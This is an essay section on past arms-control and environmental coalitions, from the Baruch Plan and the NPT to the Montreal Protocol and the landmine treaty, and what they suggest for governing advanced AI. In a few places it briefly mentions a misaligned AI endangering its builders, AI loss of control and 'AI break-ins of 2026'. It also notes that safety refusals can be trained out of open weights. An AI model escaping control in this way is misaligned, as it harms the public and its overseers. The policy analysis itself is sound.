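The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons proposed joint control of development, the most demanding mandate of all, and it failed. Five later groups formed around less demanding mandates. All five still exist and have many members, but it is hard to establish how much any of them slowed the spread of weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

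The atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made international control an urgent question, although a few insiders had raised it earlier. In July 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb project. Churchill sharply rejected the idea, according to Fischer's history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 12 September 1945 the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, advised President Truman to make Moscow a direct offer. Stimson expected the Soviets to dismiss anything from a group of nations, and to grow more suspicious if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

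Truman sought international control of atomic energy through the United Nations. On 15 November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the UN take up the problem. The Soviet Union agreed on 27 December, on condition that the Security Council, where it had a veto, direct the work. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states, the eleven then on the Security Council plus Canada.

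The American proposal grew out of a report for the State Department, written largely by a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group concluded that inspectors could not police nuclear industries run by national governments, so it recommended that an international authority own every mine, refinery and reactor that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants over several countries so that no country would gain much by seizing the nearest ones if the arrangement broke down. Violations would also be easier to detect, because any dangerous plant the authority did not own would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

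Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how, but only once the control system was working.

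Zaidi and Dafoe show in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the order of steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the United States. An early step was a survey of every country's uranium, which would have told Washington a great deal about the Soviet programme while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

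Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then set up controls. Each state would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. The Americans could not accept this plan either, because they would have had to disarm without knowing whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

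The Soviets were building their own bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had put the head of the secret police, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Under the Baruch Plan, foreign inspectors could have identified targets for an attack on that programme, and the United States and its friends dominated the UN bodies that would have run the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files in which, in November 1946, he approved a Soviet offer of permanent international inspection, but it cautions that he may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

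On 30 December 1946, almost 17 months after Hiroshima, the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They were never carried out, because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The commission gave up in 1949 after some 200 sessions, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August that year.

Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. Shane Maddock thinks Baruch designed it as propaganda. Others stress his fear of Soviet cheating, or his vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Historians also disagree about whether the discovery of Soviet spies in the bomb project hardened American policy. Vladislav Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had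 more than enough causes, and that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have prevented it.

That is convincing about Stalin. But Baruch also spent most of his effort on the veto, which critics at the time thought almost irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule.

The United States' fallback was to corner the world's uranium. In October 1946 an American delegate suggested that the allies hold so much of it that outsiders "must pay the price of admission" by renouncing nuclear weapons. For several years the United States, Britain and Canada bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Many American officials thought the Soviets would need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but they took four. In 1963 South Africa broke ranks by selling uranium to France without safeguards.

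The American attempt to control the uranium supply is the closest precedent for a coalition that relies on choke points in the chip supply chain, and it is discouraging. The comparison is inexact because uranium turned out to be fairly common and could be mined, while a rival would have to build its own lithography machines. But a chip coalition could still repeat the Americans' mistakes of underestimating how fast a determined rival could find its own supply and assuming that their suppliers would stay loyal.

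### The International Atomic Energy Agency

By 1953 American officials had concluded that it was too late to verify whether either superpower had hidden a stock of bombs. On 12 August that year the Soviet Union tested what the Americans took to be a hydrogen bomb. American companies were also starting to worry about losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed to the UN that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs and reactors use) to a new agency. The agency would distribute it for peaceful use, and military stockpiles would gradually shrink.

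The Soviet Union dismissed the scheme. It wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the scheme would spread bomb material around the world. Molotov understood the physics better than his American counterpart did. When the Soviets asked how the United States proposed to prevent that spread, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found". On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation.

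In early 1955 the United States began talks in Washington on the statute of an International Atomic Energy Agency with seven friendly governments, those of Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. It had brought in the last five because they produced uranium. The eight planned to agree on the statute and set up the agency before inviting everyone else. On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. It hoped for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC. Fischer thinks the Soviet decision to take part would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

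The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the group on 27 February 1956, and the twelve members finished drafting the statute in under eight weeks. A conference of 82 states approved it on 23 October. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, report in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that 70 of those states signed it on 26 October. The statute's minimum-participation clause required 18 ratifications, including at least three from five leading nuclear states. It came into force on 29 July 1957, a little over three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech.

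Members accepted inspections in exchange for help. Joining obliged a state only to pay its share of the budget. A state that obtained nuclear material or equipment through the agency also had to promise not to use it for any military purpose, and to accept safeguards, the agency's term for the records, reports and inspections that check whether a state is keeping that promise. The nuclear powers needed no help, so they exposed almost nothing to inspection. Most other members expected to receive far more than they contributed.

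India devised the formula for the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It gave seats to the five members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced member in each region not covered by those five, for as long as they kept that status. Because the formula named no countries, the board could later seat China without changing it. An AI agency could use the same formula to seat the United States and China for their technical capabilities, and the leading states of Africa and Latin America, which might otherwise have no say, as the most advanced in their regions.

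The founders wrote most of the rules, but other states had some influence. Amendments had to be submitted early and needed a two-thirds majority at the conference, but about half of those that came to a vote passed. Several gave more power to the general conference, where every member has a seat.

Little of Eisenhower's original plan for the International Atomic Energy Agency survived. He had four main tasks in mind for it, chiefly reversing the arms race, but Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of them was likely to be achieved soon. The agency never became a bank for fissile material, mainly because Congress preferred that the United States supply friendly countries directly. The United States had made 42 agreements to do so by the end of 1959.

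Little evidence suggests that the agency slowed proliferation in its first decade. By 1956, American officials had recognised that promoting nuclear energy and controlling it worked against each other. They continued because withdrawing would have left the market to less careful suppliers. Some AI developers use the same argument to justify competing. The founders' more useful achievement was setting up an inspectorate ten years before a stronger treaty needed one.

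### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) grew out of warnings that nuclear weapons would spread. Ireland had been raising the issue at the UN since 1958, and in March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. His forecast seemed more plausible after China became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, on 16 October 1964.

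The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament was already meeting in Geneva, so no founding conference was necessary. Its members included states from both Cold War alliances and eight that belonged to neither. The United States proposed a draft non-proliferation treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union proposed its own in September.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) between themselves. In Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help others make them. In Article II, all other members promise not to acquire them. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a Russian account, describes how Washington had to negotiate with Moscow and its NATO allies at the same time. The hardest issue was West Germany. The United States had been offering its allies a jointly crewed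 nuclear-armed fleet, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany too close to control of nuclear weapons. Washington let the proposal lapse, and Moscow accepted that American weapons could stay in Europe under American control.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union separately introduced identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. They were backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War at the time. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July, almost three years after the first American draft. It could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it, which they had done by 5 March 1970.

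States without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for agreeing not to acquire them. They kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and were promised help developing it, and in return they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection too. States could also leave with three months' notice. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, largely because Mexico pressed for a separate article on it in September 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* traces that demand to a fear of "second class status". The article sets no deadline, and states have argued about it ever since.

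Diplomats usually describe the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as resting equally on peaceful technology, non-proliferation and disarmament. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, argues that this description hides a conflict between the fear of more countries getting the bomb and the fear of the superpowers' arms race. The treaty did much more to limit the spread of the bomb than to limit the arms race. The world's stock of warheads kept growing after 1968 and had increased by more than half by its peak in 1986.

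More than 50 states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alongside its three sponsors on the first day, and about 190 now belong. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. Part of the evidence for the treaty's effect is that fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than was forecast. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought that as many as 15 more countries had reasons to develop them. Only five have done so since, and one of those, South Africa, gave its weapons up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), which calls the size of the treaty's contribution debatable.

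It is debatable how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because a state that has already decided against the bomb loses little by signing. Fischer estimated that 40 to 50 countries could make a simple nuclear device and thought that most held back for political reasons, such as the protection of an ally. The treaty also failed to stop some determined states. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the treaty probably mattered for undecided states because it gave each of them some assurance that its neighbours were holding back too. Players in a stag hunt need the same assurance, since each gains from cooperating only if the others do.

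### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. In the IAEA talks of 1956 India had opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in that reactor.

The main exporters were already meeting as the Zangger Committee to work out what the NPT required of them, but France had not signed the treaty and took no part. The United States therefore organised a new group outside the treaty. Seven suppliers met secretly in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

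The seven supplier states disagreed mainly over commercial interests, and not along Cold War lines. France and West Germany, which had plants to sell, resisted a rule that would have made buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. The Soviet Union favoured that rule. On 27 January 1976, about 20 months after India's nuclear test, the seven agreed to a weaker rule. They would sell items on a common list only if the buyer accepted safeguards on those items and promised not to use them for explosives. They would also show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two routes to bomb material.

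The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 15 members by the time it published its guidelines in 1978. It did not meet again until March 1991, just after the Gulf War. Inspectors then found how much of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had relied on ordinary industrial equipment from Western companies. In 1992 the group adopted a stricter export rule and added a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. It now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

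France cancelled the sale of a plutonium plant to South Korea in 1976 and backed out of a similar deal with Pakistan in 1978. American pressure contributed heavily to both decisions, so the group deserves only part of the credit. West Germany went ahead with a large sale to Brazil. Pakistan turned to enrichment and bought much of what it needed in Europe, often components that were not on the list. The controls probably slowed Pakistan's program and made it more expensive, but they did not stop it from getting the bomb.

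In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India, whose 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could then buy reactors without giving up its weapons. A coalition that denies chips to outsiders should expect similar requests for exemptions once an outsider becomes a useful ally.

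### The Australia Group

In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iran had been attacked with chemical weapons during its war with Iraq. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies, often legally, since the same chemicals are used to make pesticides and plastics. Several governments then restricted exports, but each had its own list, so a buyer refused in one country could try another.

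Australia proposed a meeting to align the lists. Fifteen Western countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, 15 months after the UN report. They signed no treaty but agreed to keep comparing and strengthening their controls, while each government remained free to decide on individual sales. The common list had grown to more than 50 chemicals by the early 1990s, when the group also began to cover biological weapons. It now has 43 participants, including the European Union. India joined in 2018 after years of criticising such groups as cartels.

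The controls came too late to stop Iraq from acquiring chemical weapons, which it used to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in March 1988. They made later purchases slower and more conspicuous, but nobody can say with confidence how many programmes they prevented. They also do not cover domestic sales. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought the ingredients in Japan, one of the founding members.

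Australia could coordinate other governments without being a leading chemical exporter because they had already decided to act and only needed a coordinator. This precedent is encouraging for middle powers that want to start an AI coalition, but it is less helpful to one that wants to persuade the United States or China to do something they have not already decided to do.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

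On 9 December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. No law allowed anyone to confiscate them, so the United States let the ship go.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003. Eleven states met in Madrid on 12 June: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands, Poland, Australia and Japan. In Paris on 4 September, they agreed on a short statement of principles. Each state would use its existing legal powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related material through its own territory, waters, ports and airspace. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget.

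More than 100 states have since endorsed the principles. Russia did so in 2004, while China has stayed out. The United States also made separate agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many shipowners register, so that its navy can quickly get permission to board ships registered there. These agreements may have mattered more than dozens of endorsements, because a large share of the world's merchant ships sail under a few flags.

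Supporters usually cite the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship that Germany and Italy diverted in October 2003 while it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December, but it had been negotiating since the spring. American officials have disagreed about whether the initiative played any part in the seizure, and the governments involved could have done the same without it. Participants keep most interceptions secret, so outsiders cannot judge how many more there have been.

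### Whether it takes a shock

| Attempt | Trigger | Founders | First agreed text | Months from trigger to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 12 | None (vote on 30 December 1946) | None |
| IAEA | Soviet thermonuclear test, 12 August 1953 | 8, then 12 | 23 October 1956 | 38 |
| NPT | Chinese test, 16 October 1964 | 2, in effect | 12 June 1968 | 44 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Indian test, 18 May 1974 | 7 | 27 January 1976 | 20 |
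| Australia Group | UN report on chemical attacks, March 1984 | 15 and the European Commission | June 1985 | 15 |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Missile ship, 9 December 2002 | 11 | 4 September 2003 | 9 |

Every attempt in the table followed a shock, but this is weaker evidence that shocks cause agreements than it seems, because it is easy in hindsight to find an alarming event shortly before any agreement. The NPT had been on the UN's agenda for six years before the Chinese test, and fear of losing reactor sales may have mattered as much as the Soviet bomb in the creation of the IAEA. A shock seems to speed up work that some governments already want to do.

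Hiroshima was the largest shock, and it led to the only failure. It revealed how terrible the bomb was, but it also showed Stalin that the bomb worked. The three informal groups followed events that exposed a specific gap in the rules, which a handful of suppliers could close without giving up any of their own weapons. Similarly, a spectacular demonstration of what an AI system can do might start a race instead of a coalition. A visible loss of control would be more useful for building a coalition, since no government wants to copy it. The AI break-ins of 2026 were mild examples of such a loss of control.

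After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, radioactive fallout reached Sweden before the Soviet Union admitted to the disaster. Exactly five months after the accident, IAEA members adopted a convention that requires states to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They could act this quickly because the agency already had staff, a meeting place and earlier guidelines to work from, and because the convention required very little of them. A coalition that wants to make use of an AI accident should have its text ready beforehand.

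The dates also suggest that treaties are too slow for a developer like Karnofsky's Magma, whose lead lasts two years at most. The two treaties in the table took more than three years to negotiate and then had to wait for ratification. The three informal groups took nine to twenty months, but they coordinated export rules or police powers that governments already had. None had to create an inspectorate or persuade anyone to stop building weapons.

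Members' attention also fades. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting for more than a decade and tightened its rules only after a second scandal. A break that long would be too risky for an AI coalition, so its founding text should set a date for the next meeting.

### Whether rivals can found a group together

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated at least twice to control the spread of nuclear technology, through the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Both arrangements restricted other countries. The two failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, which would have restricted them as well. They did not limit their own missiles until the SALT agreements of 1972, almost 23 years after the first Soviet test, when their forces were roughly equal. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on questions of survival.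 SALT does show this, but the agreements came late, when the two countries already had tens of thousands of warheads.

The easiest agreement for the United States and China to reach would therefore be one that kept frontier AI from everyone else. It would have some value, since fewer developers means fewer chances of a catastrophe. But it would leave the two largest programmes racing, and other countries would object to second-class status, as Mexico did. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the NPT and the IAEA among the models for a global limit on training. Both are good precedents for tracking materials and inspecting sites, but poor ones for a pause, because neither made a nuclear power stop building weapons.

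One reason to expect more cooperation on AI than on nuclear weapons is that a misaligned AI system would endanger the country that built it, whereas each superpower could feel safer with a larger arsenal. But this helps only if both governments believe in the danger, and so far neither has acted as if it did.

The IAEA's founding offers some support for starting without a rival. The United States began with friendly countries, told the Soviet Union it would not wait but left it free to join, and the Soviet Union asked to take part within 15 months. However, the agency offered the Soviet Union prestige and technology and demanded almost nothing in return, so a coalition that asked China to slow down could not count on the same response.

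### Where the comparison with AI fails

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear technology is in many ways a poor guide to AI. The most obvious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. A bomb needs kilograms of factory-produced metal, and a navy can stop the ship that carries it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could be copied over an ordinary gigabit connection in a little over two hours. No equivalent of the Proliferation Security Initiative could intercept that transfer, so control of existing models depends on security wherever the weights are stored.

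*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. This resembles the nuclear bargain, with chips in place of reactors. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Supplier controls on chips should therefore be harder to evade than nuclear ones were.

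Compute thresholds for AI would not last as well as nuclear ones. For decades, the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, and the figure has lasted because the physics does not change. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case for all of the proposals. Verification is also harder for AI, because a training run releases nothing like the radioactive particles that allowed American aircraft to detect the first Soviet nuclear test.

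In 1946 governments owned the whole nuclear industry, whereas private companies now lead in AI. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because the supplier groups dealt mainly with private chemical and engineering firms, which governments controlled by refusing export licences. The larger problem is that AI companies own the finished system and can use it themselves, whereas the nuclear companies sold parts.

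People in the 1950s expected enormous benefits from nuclear technology, as people now do from AI. Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Those hopes gave countries a good reason to accept inspection in exchange for access to the technology. AI is already valuable enough to make a similar offer even more attractive, but its value also makes restraint more expensive for suppliers, who lose sales, and for governments, which give up growth.

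Safe uses are also harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a power reactor on fuel that is too weak for a bomb, and inspectors can check that it does. Oppenheimer's group also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in isotopes that would spoil it for weapons. They admitted that a capable state could reverse the process, and the idea never worked well enough to rely on. Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests have a similar difficulty, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

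Additional nuclear weapons add little security once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack. The superpowers could agree to ceilings in 1972 because neither gave up much by accepting one. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful, so a government that accepted a ceiling on AI would give up more than the superpowers did.

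## Growing from a founding group to wide membership

The nuclear groups mostly tried to stop other countries from acquiring what their leading members already had. The ozone treaties are a better guide to winning over opponents, because a few governments persuaded almost all the others to give up chemicals that their own industries relied on.

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The evidence was thin when formal talks on limits began in December 1986. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick (2005), recalls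 that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Governments therefore accepted real costs to prevent a danger predicted mostly by computer models. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants them to do the same about AI.

### The Toronto Group and the European Community

A working group under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began drafting an ozone treaty in 1982. Two years later Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States formed the Toronto Group to seek a worldwide ban on CFCs in most spray cans. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, offered a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity. Each side was asking the other to copy what it had already done at home. European factories also had spare capacity, so production could have kept growing under the cap.

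Benedick blames the European position largely on a few chemical companies, whose executives often sat on official delegations. The Americans once came across a Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer.

The two sides still disagreed when a conference in Vienna finished the text on 22 March 1985 (Hansard, 1985), so the Vienna Convention contained no limits. Its members promised to share research and to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. Twenty nations signed it at the time, and most were slow to ratify it, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*.

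Proposals for an AI framework convention often cite the Vienna Convention on ozone. The convention on its own did not reduce CFC production, but the conference that adopted it also asked UNEP to keep negotiating a protocol limiting CFCs, with a target date of 1987. Without that date, countries might never have agreed on the protocol.

Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* lists this "ozone hole" as one of the things that prompted an effective response. Benedick says that during the negotiations, most scientists regarded it as an anomaly because the models had not predicted it. Both accounts may be right, because a discovery can alarm the public before negotiators can use it as evidence.

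The Community's resistance weakened as West Germany came to favour deep cuts. In January 1987 the Community's rotating presidency also passed from Britain, which opposed such cuts, to Belgium, which was more sympathetic. Members of the US Congress meanwhile introduced bills to restrict imports from countries without similar controls.

The coalition also nearly lost its most powerful member. Late in the talks, Reagan administration officials who opposed controls tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped the supporters of controls, and President Reagan personally decided in favour of strong ones.

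### What the Montreal Protocol required

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Americans had wanted to cut CFCs by up to 95 per cent. The compromise was to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from the middle of 1989 and halve it within about ten years.

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The United States and the Community each consumed very roughly 30 per cent. Without one of them, the protocol could have started only if almost everyone else had ratified it, and without both it could not have started. The rule therefore ensured that the agreement would cover most of the world's consumption, without naming any country or giving any a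 veto. The American delegation had asked for 90 per cent, which might have let Japan or the Soviet Union block the treaty alone. The members met the two-thirds condition on time.

Members phased in the non-party measures. In 1990 they stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement. They then restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and in 1993 they stopped selling CFCs to outsiders. Members could exempt an outsider that proved it was keeping to the agreement's limits. Taiwan, which could not join a UN treaty, followed the limits largely to protect its exports.

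These penalties were more credible than most because they benefited members' own manufacturers, which would otherwise have lost customers to factories in countries without limits.

Developing countries had a fair complaint, since they had used few CFCs and stood to lose a cheap means of refrigeration. An Indian diplomat told Benedick it was a "rich man's problem". The protocol allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. The extra $80 million helped to bring in China in 1991 and India in 1992, which together had more than a third of the world's people.

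The first limits were much too weak. In March 1988 an international scientific panel established that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, which the models behind the protocol had not predicted. Members could respond quickly because the protocol required expert panels to review the science, economics and available technology at least every four years. Under the treaty text in Pick-upau's *Montreal Protocol*, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed after a review, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification.

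In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to over 90, although adding a chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

An AI coalition could copy this division of labour, with experts proposing new thresholds and members adopting them by vote. But it would need to work much faster, because at the rate of progress assumed earlier, a compute threshold left unchanged for four years would be 81 times too high.

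### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring some to market in about five years if it had a commercial reason to. That September, an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. American producers feared that the United States would otherwise regulate them alone and leave the market to the Europeans.

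On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after the panel reported ozone losses, the company announced that it would stop making them.

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy who studied the industry in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects accounts that treat this mainly as a business strategy. According to these accounts, CFCs were a low-margin product that many firms could make, while the substitutes would be more expensive and fewer firms could produce them. A worldwide phase-out would therefore create a market that DuPont was well placed to win. Suspicious Europeans believed that the Americans already had substitutes ready.

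According to Benedick, the treaty also set targets that existing technology could not yet meet, but companies now knew that the CFC market would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T announced a solvent derived from citrus fruit for cleaning circuit boards, while IBM, Nortel and Motorola found ways to do without CFCs in their factories. Replacing CFCs cost much less than the industry had forecast.

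Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so members added them to the protocol in 2016.

### What brought nearly everyone in

By 2009 every member state of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes the treaty's wide membership mostly to its trade measures. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers. South Korea had a growing electronics industry and wanted to make its own CFCs, but it joined in 1992, and the threat to its exports seems to have been a large part of the reason.

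The fund is probably the main reason China and India joined, since both had made help with the costs a condition of joining. The trade measures alone might not have persuaded them, because their large home markets made them less dependent on exports. Scholars who emphasise the expert panels, such as Parson, are mostly explaining why the limits became stricter and why industry could meet them. Substitutes helped both to widen membership and to meet the limits, because they made joining and complying cheaper.

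Nobody can separate these effects cleanly, because most countries joined while the trade measures, the fund and the substitutes were all being introduced. The United States, the largest consumer, also hardly needed an incentive. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost the country about $21 billion over the following decades. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and more than $3.5 trillion if others took part. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such figures central to explaining why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and resisted the Kyoto Protocol.

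AI restraint has no comparable estimate, and acting alone would accomplish less, since a careful country remains exposed to everyone else's systems.

### Landmines

Canada and its partners in the landmine treaty decided not to wait for the great powers. By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on landmines, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users of mines would not. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a meeting of 50 states in Ottawa and ended it by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed in December 1997.

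Canada worked with a core group that included Norway, Austria, Belgium, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty, and Norway hosted the final negotiations under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took part throughout, bringing evidence from minefields and hospitals and pressing reluctant governments at home. Before the signing, the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, were named joint winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. Campaigners have monitored compliance ever since, so the founders did not have to create an inspectorate.

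The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay, permission to keep some mines that protect anti-tank weapons, and a way to leave the treaty during a war. The others refused, so it didn't sign. Russia and China didn't sign either. The treaty needed 40 ratifications, which could come from any countries, and came into force in March 1999.

The treaty has no trade sanctions, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It also seems to have influenced non-members. For more than two decades, the United States used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaty, because the American military had little need for such mines in the wars it was fighting.

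Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a harder test of the treaty. In 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine mines that the treaty bans, and in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the remaining geographical limits on American use of them. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia filed to leave the treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five withdrawals had taken effect by 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

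Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed in the treaty. Ukraine could not legally leave during the war, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members say the text does not allow this.

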